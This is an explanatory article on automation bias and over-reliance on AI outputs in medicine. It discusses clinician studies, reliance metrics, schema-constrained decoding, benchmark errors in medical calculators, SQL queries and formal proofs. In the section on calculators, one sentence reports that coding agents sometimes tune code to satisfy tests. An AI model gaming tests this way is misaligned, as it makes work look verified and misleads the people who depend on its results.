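# Over-trust in AI-generated reasoning and code in high-stakes work

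## Trust, reliance and automation bias

Over-trust in AI means relying on an AI system's output more than its correctness justifies. Decades ago, engineers and psychologists studied the same problem in pilots and users of hospital software. The problem now also arises with language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use them to draft answers, chains of reasoning and working software.

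A physician deciding whether a patient with an irregular heartbeat needs a blood thinner might ask the assistant in the hospital's record system for the patient's yearly risk of stroke. The language model behind the assistant writes a short program that pulls the patient's age and diagnoses from the record, applies a scoring formula and returns 4.2%. The program runs without crashing, but the screen would look the same whether it applied the right formula to the right data or counted an old, mistaken diagnosis as a current one. When is the physician justified in trusting the 4.2%?

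The program in this example is executable output, meaning something a model produces that a computer can run, such as a script or a database query. If the model had filled in a risk-assessment form instead, that would be structured output, which is output in a fixed format. Most of the terms for describing what the physician does next come from research on older and simpler machines.

### Attitude and act

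Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behavior that may follow. Trust and reliance often occur together, but an operator may trust an autopilot and not have time to engage it. People may also rely on advice they don't trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still seems the best option. The physician might use the 4.2% only because she has eleven patients waiting. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the motives for relying on a system that are separate from trust in it.

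People's reports of how much they rely on AI can be a poor guide to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A hospital that surveys its staff about their trust in a tool will learn rather little about how they use it.

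Over-reliance is accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse, and give examples of both. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of under-reliance is paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers and lost the benefit. Under-reliance attracts less research, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that it can do as much harm. A physician who dismisses a correct warning of high stroke risk may leave a patient unprotected.

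Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the case at hand. This is a demanding standard because it requires what Lee and See call resolution (trust that changes noticeably when the system's capability changes) and specificity (trust that attaches to a particular function instead of the whole machine). Specificity matters a good deal with language models because their abilities are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described leading systems as "jagged", meaning that they are strong on some hard tasks but fail at simpler ones. Trust that fits a model's average performance will be too high for some requests and too low for others.

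### From the cockpit to the clinic

In the 1990s, as flight computers took over work such as planning fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults, psychologists began to describe what they called automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied it in pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. They defined it by the errors that follow when people rely on automated cues instead of looking carefully for themselves, using the cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

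The errors come in two kinds. An error of commission is following a wrong directive from the aid, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when the physician prescribes based on a miscalculated 4.2%. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when she overlooks a recent bleed in the patient's notes because no warning appeared beside the score.

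In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people missed events when an automated aid was silent and how often they followed the aid when it was wrong. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task with 100 events that called for a response, and half of them had a monitoring aid. The aid was right on 88 events, silent on six and wrong on six. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always accurate. Those students still missed an average of 2.44 of the six events on which the aid was silent, while the unaided students missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives.

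The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the unaided group. The whole advantage came from the 88 events that the aid got right (83.03 correct against 71.85). On the 12 events where the aid failed, subtraction gives about 5.6 correct responses for students with the aid and about 11.8 for students without it.

In the experiment, the aid caught 94% of events, but the students who used it guessed on average that it caught about 81%. They relied on it too much even though they underestimated its reliability, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that over-reliance is just too much trust. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

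Complacency and automation bias differ, though writers often use the terms interchangeably. Complacency is a lapse in monitoring, as when an operator stops checking the gauges because the machine has worked for months. Automation bias also covers the weight a person gives the machine's output when making a decision, and it can affect someone who is looking straight at contrary evidence. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) cite human-factors studies in which some people followed wrong advice after viewing everything they needed to reject it, a pattern they call "looking but not seeing". Requiring a complacent physician to open the patient's record may therefore solve the problem, but a physician with automation bias may read the record and still agree with the machine's advice.

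Lyell and colleagues applied the cockpit design to medicine. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios the system gave a correct alert, in some it gave no alerts and the students knew this, and in some it gave no alert about the dangerous drug and a false one about a safe drug. The researchers told all the students to double-check alerts against a drug reference in the system. Without alerts, students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%, and incorrect ones raised it to 77.8%. The share who wrongly withheld a safe drug rose from 7.4% without alerts to 64.3% after a false alert.

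The software helped students a great deal when it worked, but when it failed, they did worse than they would have without it. Interruptions and more complicated cases did not measurably change the bias, which is evidence against the view that only overloaded people are prone to it.

In *Black Box Warning*, Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) expected language models to lead to errors of both commission and omission in the clinic. Their example of commission is a physician who, on a model's advice, starts antiretroviral drugs too early in a patient with HIV and a fungal meningitis. One of their examples of omission is a consultation in which allergies never come up. Trials have since tested physicians with wrong advice from language models, but the best-known measurement of automation bias in medicine predates those trials.

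### The mammography experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

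Inexperienced readers chose the right category on 79.7% of images when the AI's suggestion was right and on 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers went from 81.3% to 24.8%. Very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of practice according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), went from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. That group had only five readers, compared with 11 in each of the others.

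The researchers simulated the AI and chose which suggestions would be wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the readings. Because every image came with a suggestion, the drop from 79.7% to 19.8% reflects the difference between good and bad advice, and it cannot show how the same readers would have done on those 12 images without advice. The figures are strong evidence that wrong suggestions can sway radiologists, but poor evidence of how often this happens in a screening programme.

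Studies that compare readers with and without AI have more mixed results. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable without AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable both times. This result is more encouraging about expertise than the mammography study's, though each percentage is based on 30 readings.

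Expertise gave less protection when the AI failed to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The same review, however, describes a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.0. Both results can be true because a good aid is right far more often than it is wrong, so its gains outweigh its losses on average, as Skitka's students illustrate.

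It is also unclear whether automation causes the bias. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### Counting abandoned answers

Averages don't show how often people give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and neither do some direct counts of automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainees in breast imaging, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. That count alone doesn't distinguish a trainee who would have made the same mistake unaided from one who gave up the right answer.

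Schemmer and colleagues proposed a way to tell them apart. The person answers first, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. Two ratios follow:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

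Both ratios exclude cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell from an unchanged answer whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. In an invented example with two physicians and 100 cases, each physician alone gets 60 right and the AI gets 80 right.

| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Physician A right at the end | Physician B right at the end |
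|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 24 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 75 | 75 |

Both physicians improve from 60 to 75, so an evaluation that reported only accuracy would not distinguish them. Physician A has a RAIR of 24/32, or 75%, and an RSR of 3/12, or 25%. She takes most good advice but abandons nine of the 12 correct answers that the AI contradicted. Physician B has a RAIR of 50% and an RSR of 92%, so he keeps his own answer more often than she does, whether the AI is right or wrong.

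The arithmetic generalises. If nobody changes an answer that the AI agrees with, then

change in accuracy = (share of cases first wrong, AI right) × RAIR − (share first right, AI wrong) × (1 − RSR).

As the AI improves, the second share shrinks. If the AI is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent of the physician's, only three cases in 100 would test her self-reliance. Even if she deferred to the AI in all three, the average would barely change.

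A physician who always copied the AI in the table would score 80, better than either colleague, with an RSR of zero. Schemmer and colleagues accept that if the AI's errors have no detectable pattern, the best policy is to follow whichever party is more accurate on average. Selective reliance helps only when some errors are recognisable. In the example, it could raise the score to 92 if the physician took all the good advice and kept every correct first answer. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between a person who made a mistake because of an AI's advice and one who could not have solved the case anyway, and in medicine that difference seems hard to dismiss.

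Their own experiment shows that the two ratios can move separately. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the chosen reviews. One group also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI's verdict. RAIR was 38.9% in that group and 29.6% in the group without highlights, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while RSR hardly differed (69.5% and 71.9%). The highlights therefore seem to have helped people accept good advice without making them noticeably more likely to accept bad advice. This change would not have shown up in a trust questionnaire, since average trust ratings were almost the same in both groups (4.4 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale).

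Other explanations have done worse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to accept more good advice (higher RAIR) than explanations that showed only which features mattered. They also led people to give up more of their own correct answers (lower RSR) than no explanation did.

Evidence of this quality is still limited. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Ten used RAIR, nine used RSR, and 20 of the 22 had lay people or crowd workers as participants. Both measures require people to give a first answer of their own, and asking for one may make them think harder than they would at work. The physician with the 4.2% gave no estimate before the number appeared, so RAIR and RSR are undefined for her. They are also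 undefined for people who ask a model for a program because they could not have written it themselves.

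## What it proves when an output parses, runs or passes a check

The physician knows that the program behind the 4.2% ran, because it returned a number. She may also know that the hospital's software accepted the number into a form. Each of these facts rules out only some mistakes.

Suppose she also asks for the patient's kidney function, which affects the dose of some blood thinners. The model has to find the patient's age, sex and creatinine level (creatinine is a waste product the kidneys clear from the blood), put them into a formula and enter the result in a form. The table lists six things that might be true of its output, roughly from weakest guarantee to strongest.

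| What is true of the output | Errors this rules out | An error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| It parses, meaning that software can read it | Broken syntax, such as a missing bracket | The form has no field for age |
| It fits the schema | Missing fields and wrong data types | The form gives the age as 65, but the record has 60 |
| It runs without error | Crashes on this patient's data | The formula uses the women's constant for a man |
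| It passes tests | Wrong results on the test cases | The same wrong constant, if every test patient is a woman |
| A proof shows that it meets its specification | Any departure from the specification, within the proof's assumptions | The specification contains the wrong constant |
| It answers the question asked | Mistakes in reading the question, choosing the data or computing the answer | The laboratory mislabelled the blood sample |

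A schema describes the fields an output must have and the type of data in each. An output has schema validity if it has those fields and types, whatever their values. A specification states exactly what a program should do. Semantic correctness, in the last row, means that the output states or computes what the user's question called for. The physician wants semantic correctness, but no software can check it in general, because she asks her question in ordinary language and may not type everything she means by it.

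The rows are only loosely ordered. A model that replies "about 53" in a sentence may have answered the question, even though the reply fits no schema. A proof that a program never crashes covers every input, but one test with a known answer can reveal more about whether the program's numbers are right. In some experiments with schemas, moving an output up one row made it worse on another.

### How software holds a model to a format

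Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software around it picks one and adds it to the text. A model that simply has instructions to fill in a form may drop a bracket or write "about 1.5" where the form needs a number. Constrained decoding prevents this by taking away some of the choices. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, describes how Outlines, one program for the purpose, does it:

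1. Before the model writes anything, the software turns the schema into a state machine, which is a map of every point that a valid output can pass through and of what may follow at each one.
2. At each step, the software finds the current point on the map and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output.
3. It blocks all other tokens, however highly the model scored them.
4. It picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the text and moves to the next point on the map.
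5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the form is complete.

When the schema requires a positive number for the field "creatinine", the software blocks letters and quotation marks, so the model's next token has to begin a number. After a 1, the model can add another digit or a decimal point, or end the field. The result will be a number, but 1.5, 15 and 5.1 all satisfy the schema. If the record has no creatinine result and the schema does not allow an empty value, the model has to make one up.

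Chavan tested five small models on 14 tasks with and without constrained decoding. Without it, 78.6% to 100% of each model's outputs fitted the schema, and with it all of them did. The content often improved too. Two models had read the prices on a receipt correctly but written them as text, which other software cannot add up, and the constraint made them write numbers instead. The smallest Llama model's content score rose from 77.1% to 98.6% with XGrammar, another constrained decoding program.

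Other mistakes passed the schema check. One task called for a web search and an email, and the smallest model requested only the search. Its output was valid because the schema required at least one action. A stricter schema could have required both, but that might not have ensured a usable email. Another model's output on the same task contained both actions and every required field, but the body of the email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

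A strict format can also introduce mistakes. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave a small model 200 requests to book meetings. When the instructions only asked for JSON, a common text format for data, every output was valid and 91.5% of the bookings were right. When software enforced the format, every output was still valid, but only 48.0% of the bookings were right. One request was for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the model produced a valid calendar entry with the correct date, time, attendee and topic but a duration of 180 minutes.

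Ray's explanation is that small models need to work things out in writing, and a tight schema leaves no room for this. That makes sense for arithmetic but fits the calendar results less well, because 102 of the 104 failures under enforcement were wrong only in the duration, which the request stated outright. The effect also varies a great deal between models. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, compared asking for JSON with enforcing it on 200 school mathematics problems. Enforcement cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 80.5% to 55.2%, but lowered that of Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, by only 1.2 percentage points. One of the models in Ray's tests became more accurate under enforcement.

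Verma also tested tool calls, in which a model asks another program to do something, such as create a calendar entry, by naming a function and supplying its arguments. Without schema enforcement, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrote every call in a valid format, yet only 55.5% and 54.5% of their calls matched the expected function and arguments. Enforcing the schema left those figures unchanged. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100% and the share of correct calls from 52.0% to 57.5%. The gain in correct calls may come mostly from calls that were already right in substance but badly formatted, though Verma did not report the changes to individual calls needed to check this.

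Sometimes the correct response is to make no call. Mistral-7B held back in only 46.0% of such cases and made an unnecessary call in the rest. These are small models, and Verma used 40 questions of each kind in each of five runs. But whatever a model's size, if every output already fits a format, enforcing that format has no formatting errors left to fix.

### Valid forms with wrong values

Larger models almost always produce output that fits the schema, so it is more useful to measure how often the values are right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the response with a reference answer. The sources were 5,000 sets of encyclopedia passages, 209 scanned documents and 115 meeting recordings. The models received the scans and recordings as text, so the test did not depend on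 how well they could process images or audio.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score, though newer models have since overtaken it. Its responses fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, and 79.8% of its values were exactly right. The other models showed similar gaps between schema validity and correct values. Both figures give more weight to complicated forms, and about 93% of the total weight falls on the encyclopedia passages. On those passages, GPT-5.4 scored 99.97% for schema validity and 82.5% for values. The best model on scans got 67.2% of values right, and the best on meetings got 23.7%.

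The benchmark gives no credit for values in a response that breaks the schema, so all of GPT-5.4's correct values come from the 99.3% of responses that passed. The share of correct values is 79.8% across all responses and 80.4% (79.8/99.3) among those that passed. Learning that a response passed therefore raises the expected share by only 0.6 percentage points, because a check that nearly every response passes can do little to separate good responses from bad ones.

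In one meeting, the participants described a product's target market as people aged 15 to 35, but a model entered "25 to 35". The entry has the right type and looks reasonable. Only someone who checked the transcript could find the mistake.

The benchmark probably understates how many values were acceptable. It requires an exact match, so "United States" scores zero where the reference answer is "American", as does a list with the correct items in a different order. Singh and colleagues also report a score that gives partial credit for shared words, on which GPT-5.4 reached 86.9%. But that score can be too low or too high. "United States" still scores zero because it shares no words with "American", while "25 to 35" gets 57% of the credit against "15 to 35 years" by the published formula. The true share of acceptable values is probably above 79.8%, but neither score is a reliable estimate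 of it.

Another reason for caution is that the benchmark comes from JigsawStack, which sells this kind of software and included its own model, Interfaze-Beta, in the comparison (it came sixth). The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever they could because, they say, companies usually extract data this way. A hospital that left reasoning on might get better results. Enforcing the schema, which the main test did not do, seems unlikely to close the gap. When the researchers tried it with three models on the meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

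### Calculators that run and are wrong

A model that predicts text is unreliable at arithmetic. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) gives the example of a model that calculated 0.9938 to the power of 53 as 0.7246, when the answer is 0.7192. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen et al., 2022) and *PAL* (Gao et al., 2023) both propose having the model write a program and letting a computer run it. The model still decides what to calculate, but the arithmetic no longer depends on its predictions.

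Having a model write code for a computer to run can reduce arithmetic errors without reducing formula errors, in which the model chooses the wrong formula or garbles the right one. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) counted the errors that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, made on 940 medical calculations. Running code written by the model cut arithmetic errors from 426 to 91, but formula errors rose from 757 to 776. When the researchers instead looked up the formula and gave it to the model, formula errors fell to 211. A program that runs shows that the computer could carry out its instructions, which it can do even when the formula is wrong.

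The same thing can happen to human programmers. MedCalc-Bench, which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2024, is a collection of patient notes and questions that require one of 55 medical calculators, with a reference program for each calculator. Krohn-Grimberghe compared all 55 programs with the original publications, clinical guidelines or a standard medical calculator site, and found over 20 errors.

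Some of these errors, such as a broken file path, would have been obvious to anyone who ran the program, but others gave no sign. The program for a score of chronic illness looked for liver disease under the misspelt name "liver_diease", so it never added the points for liver disease, and the reference scores for patients who had it were wrong. In another program, a mismatch between two names dropped the points for chronic ill health from APACHE-II, a score of how sick an intensive-care patient is.

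The program for kidney function had a wrong constant. It was meant to apply the CKD-EPI 2021 equation, which estimates how much blood the kidneys filter per minute, adjusted for body size. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 mg/dL, the equation is

filtration rate = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age.

The program used 0.7, which is the constant for women, in place of 0.9. For a man of 60 with a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL, the two versions give:

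- Correct constant: 142 × (1.5/0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^60 = 142 × 0.542 × 0.689, or about 53.
- Faulty constant: 142 × (1.5/0.7)^−1.2 × 0.9938^60 = 142 × 0.401 × 0.689, or about 39.

If the result persisted for several months, 53 would put the man in stage 3a of chronic kidney disease (45 to 59) and 39 in stage 3b (30 to 44). The faulty program understates kidney function by about 26% for every man with a creatinine above 0.9. It parses, runs and returns a number of the right type. A rule that rejected impossible values would not catch the error, because many patients do have a result of 39.

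A test would catch the mistake if it included a man and if someone had worked out the expected answer independently. A test with only women would miss it, because 0.7 is correct for them. A test that took its expected answers from the faulty program would also miss it. A model that repeated the mistake would then pass, and a model that correctly answered 53 would fail, because MedCalc-Bench accepts only answers within 5% of the reference for this kind of calculator. Coding agents sometimes tune code to satisfy the tests, but even when nobody has done so, passing a test shows only that the output matches the expected answers.

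The benchmark's programs contain errors, but it is less clear how many of its answers are wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe took 198 cases that a mid-range model had failed and gave them to a stronger one, GPT-5.2-Thinking, which matched the reference answer on 140. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 19 of the other 58 to faults in the reference answers or the marking, 29 to the stronger model and 10 to ambiguity. That sorting drew partly on the stronger model's own assessment, so the 19 is a rough figure. The list of over 20 errors also mixes plain mistakes, such as the misspelt name and the kidney constant, which anyone can check, with matters of version, such as replacing one formula for liver disease with its successor.

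### Right answers by wrong routes

A final answer can also be right when the work behind it is wrong. If the model misread the same man's age as 65, the correct equation would give about 51, which is within 5% of 53, so the benchmark would accept it. The error hardly matters for this patient, but a model that misreads ages will sometimes do so where age changes the treatment, and a score based on final answers would not reveal that risk.

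Wang and colleagues regraded medical calculations one step at a time. They first removed 108 faulty or outdated cases from MedCalc-Bench. They then used a language model to check whether each response used the right formula, took the right values from the patient's notes, did the arithmetic correctly and reached the right final answer. A response had to pass all four checks to count as correct. The score of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

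Some of the 19-point drop probably came from rounding rather than from right answers with bad reasoning, because the researchers also tightened the numerical tolerance from 5% to about half a unit in the last decimal place the model gave (up to two places). An answer of 10.65, for instance, now had to be within 0.005 of the true value. The judge was also fallible. On a sample of 46 questions, it agreed with medical experts 90.2% of the time about formulas and 78.3% of the time about values from the notes, although two experts agreed with each other only 84.8% of the time on each. GPT-4o is too old for its score to be a guide to current models, but the method still applies to them and can find errors that a check of the final number misses.

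A hospital could apply the same idea to the 4.2% by displaying the formula's name and the values that went into it, with their dates. A physician who checked the display could then spot a wrong diagnosis without reading any code.

### Queries about the wrong patients

The assistant's program also had to retrieve hospital records from a database with a query, usually written in a language called SQL. A mistake in a query can be harder to see than a mistake in a formula, because the result is a tidy table of numbers that doesn't show which patients were wrongly left out or included.

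*Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLINSQL, a benchmark that tests how well models write SQL queries. It has 633 questions about a large set of real hospital records without patients' names. Part of one question is how many women aged 76 to 86 on Medicare (the US public insurance for older people) were readmitted within 30 days, among those who had a heart attack and were transferred from another hospital. For each question, experts wrote a correct query and two checklists.

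The first checklist covers whether the query selects the right patients, uses the right medical codes, joins the database tables properly and calculates the right statistics. The second covers whether the table the query returns has the right column names and types, and whether its values fall in a clinically plausible range. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged every response against both checklists. Some items are essential, and a response that fails one loses all credit for the branch of the checklist that item belongs to.

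GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same company, had the best average score for results on the final test. The table shows its scores on a separate validation set, first with ordinary instructions and then with hints that supplied verified medical codes and the expected columns.

| Difficulty | Query score | Results score | Query score with hints | Results score with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
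| Easy | 54.8% | 80.0% | 58.3% | 82.7% |
| Medium | 36.4% | 75.6% | 41.1% | 85.9% |
| Hard | 37.9% | 69.8% | 42.0% | 77.0% |

With ordinary instructions, the results scored 70 to 80% while the queries behind them scored 36 to 55%. The gap may arise because flawed queries often return believable numbers. If the results checklist accepted any readmission rate between 10% and 25%, for example, a query that included the wrong patients would have a good chance of passing. The query checklist may also be too strict, since the judge may mark down a valid query that differs from the expert's, and a query can lose a lot of credit for one failed item. Both explanations are probably true to some extent. The scores are averages of partial credit, so they do not mean that 45 to 64% of the queries gave false answers.

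The effect of the hints suggests that the first explanation is at least partly right. On medium-difficulty questions, the hints raised the score for results by about 10 points but the score for queries by less than 5. Knowing which columns to return helps a model produce a table that looks right much more than it helps the model find the right patients.

Shen and colleagues also used the judge's comments to examine errors in 60 of GPT-5-mini's responses. They attributed 54% of the errors to how the query defined the group of patients, typically because it searched for a keyword instead of exact diagnosis codes. A search for "myocardial infarction" (heart attack) would also find the separate code for an old one, which is the same kind of mistake as counting an outdated diagnosis in the patient's stroke risk. Another 24% of the errors involved the format of the results and 14% the statistics.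 In some cases the model split the data into quarters where the question called for percentiles, so the figure it reported didn't match its heading.

When a query from any of these models failed to run, the researchers sent the database's error message back to the model, up to twice, and asked for a correction. Many coding tools work in a similar way. This procedure is good at removing crashes, but a query that selects the wrong patients produces no error message, so the model isn't asked to correct it. By the time a user sees the output, most of the errors that a computer can detect are gone, and a person has to look for the rest.

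### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Tests cover only the inputs that someone tries, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. In formal verification, a person or a model writes a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and a second program, the proof checker, confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that if a language model writes nonsense, the checker will reject it and make the model try again. The checker is small, and people have verified it separately, so a false proof has almost no chance of getting through.

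Unlike a schema or a test, a formal proof removes the need to trust the model's reasoning. Until recently, such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude, in a joint project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is a collection of code that other programs use for a common job, such as reading a type of file.

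A proof needs an exact statement to prove, and the project based these statements on the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to try to make it crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project turned each test into a specification that covered every possible input up to a set size. Claude then had to prove that the program would not fail on any of those inputs. In the process, it found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a security flaw in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. The checked proofs run to about 180 million lines.

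EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limits of the proofs. The 123 libraries had 239 such test programs. For each one, the proof establishes roughly that, given any input under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed built-in check. Testing could not establish this, because there are far too many possible inputs to try.

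The proof does not cover larger inputs or parts of the library that the test program never uses. It applies only to code compiled for one type of processor, so a version for a different processor would need its own proof. It also depends on the mathematical model matching the real machine. It does not show that the program's output is correct, unless one of the built-in checks happens to test for that. A library that reads dates could swap the day and the month every time and still satisfy a proof that it never crashes.

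A stronger specification gives a stronger guarantee. In the same project, OpenNET reports, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for handling zlib, a compressed data format, follows the format's published standard. That proof covers what the code does with the data, not only whether it crashes. It was possible because engineers had already specified exactly what correct zlib data looks like.

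Medical formulas also have published definitions, so the same approach could work for the kidney calculator. A proof could show that the version with the faulty constant never crashes, but not that it follows the CKD-EPI equation, because the equation gives 53 for the 60-year-old man and the program gives 39. But someone would have to copy the equation correctly into the specification, and a copying mistake is what caused the error in MedCalc-Bench. If the specification also used 0.7, the checker would accept a proof that the faulty program was right.

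Even a perfect copy of the equation doesn't determine which numbers should go into it. Krohn-Grimberghe describes a man of 51 whose creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit and 2.0 in the emergency department six days later. A model used the 1.0. In the formula for that task, halving the creatinine doubles the estimated rate at which the kidneys clear it, from about 30 to about 61 mL per minute. Both values were real results from the patient's record, and the formula and arithmetic could have been correct with either. The benchmark's rule is to use the value from the first emergency visit or hospital admission. A physician choosing a dose today would want the latest result, which may be neither of these. A specification could state either rule, but a person has to decide which one fits the question.

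## Why polished and structured answers inspire confidence

If the physician opens the program behind the 4.2%, she finds clear variable names, neat indentation and a comment above each step. None of that tells her whether the program counted an old diagnosis as a current one, but it may well reassure her. The argument that it should not reassure her much has four steps:

1. People judge content partly by its form.
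2. In human work, good form is evidence of competence, because tidy code or a fully worked derivation takes skill and care.
3. A language model produces good form at almost the same rate whether the content is right or wrong.
4. Good form from a model should therefore change a reader's belief very little, but it changes it about as much as good form from a person would.

### What tidiness is worth as evidence

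Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the argument exact. It uses odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a belief of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds the reader gave that the code was correct before she noticed it was tidy, and the posterior odds are the odds she should give afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the share of correct programs that are tidy divided by the share of incorrect programs that are tidy.

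In a hypothetical example, a human programmer's code is tidy in 80% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones, so tidiness is 4 times as common among the correct programs. A model's code is tidy in 99% of its correct programs and 90% of its incorrect ones, so tidiness is only 1.1 times as common among the correct ones.

| Belief that the program is right, before seeing the code | After seeing tidy code by the person | After seeing tidy code by the model |
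|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 52% |
| 80% | 94% | 81% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 95.4% |

A reader who gives a model's tidiness as much weight as a person's ends up with the beliefs in the middle column. If she starts out 80% confident that a program is correct, she will expect about one tidy program in 17 to be wrong, when the true figure is nearly one in five. The gap in percentage points shrinks as models improve, to about three points when she starts at 95%. But she still underestimates the error rate by a factor of 3.5, and she needs that rate to decide whether checking is worth her time.

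The model may still be reliable, and the physician may have good reason to be 95% sure, such as the model's long record of correct answers to similar questions. In that case the record justifies her confidence, and the tidiness of the answer adds almost nothing to it.

On the same invented rates, however, 1% of the model's correct programs are untidy and 10% of its wrong ones are, so untidiness cuts the odds that a program is correct to a tenth of what they were. For the human programmer, it cuts them only to a quarter. A reader who ignored tidiness altogether would therefore miss a useful warning, though a rare one.

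Real data exist for one kind of form, schema validity. On Singh and colleagues' benchmark, the share of correct values was only 0.6 percentage points higher in GPT-5.4's valid responses than in its responses overall. This implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.04, meaning that validity raises the odds that a value is correct by about 4%. The true ratio may be even closer to 1, because the benchmark counted every value in an invalid response as wrong.

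The ratio of 4 for human authors is not based on any such measurement. People also publish tidy work that is wrong, as the errors in MedCalc-Bench's medical calculators show, although it is plausible that good programmers write tidier code. If the human ratio were 2, readers who applied it to models would make the same mistake, but a smaller one.

### Do people judge content by its form?

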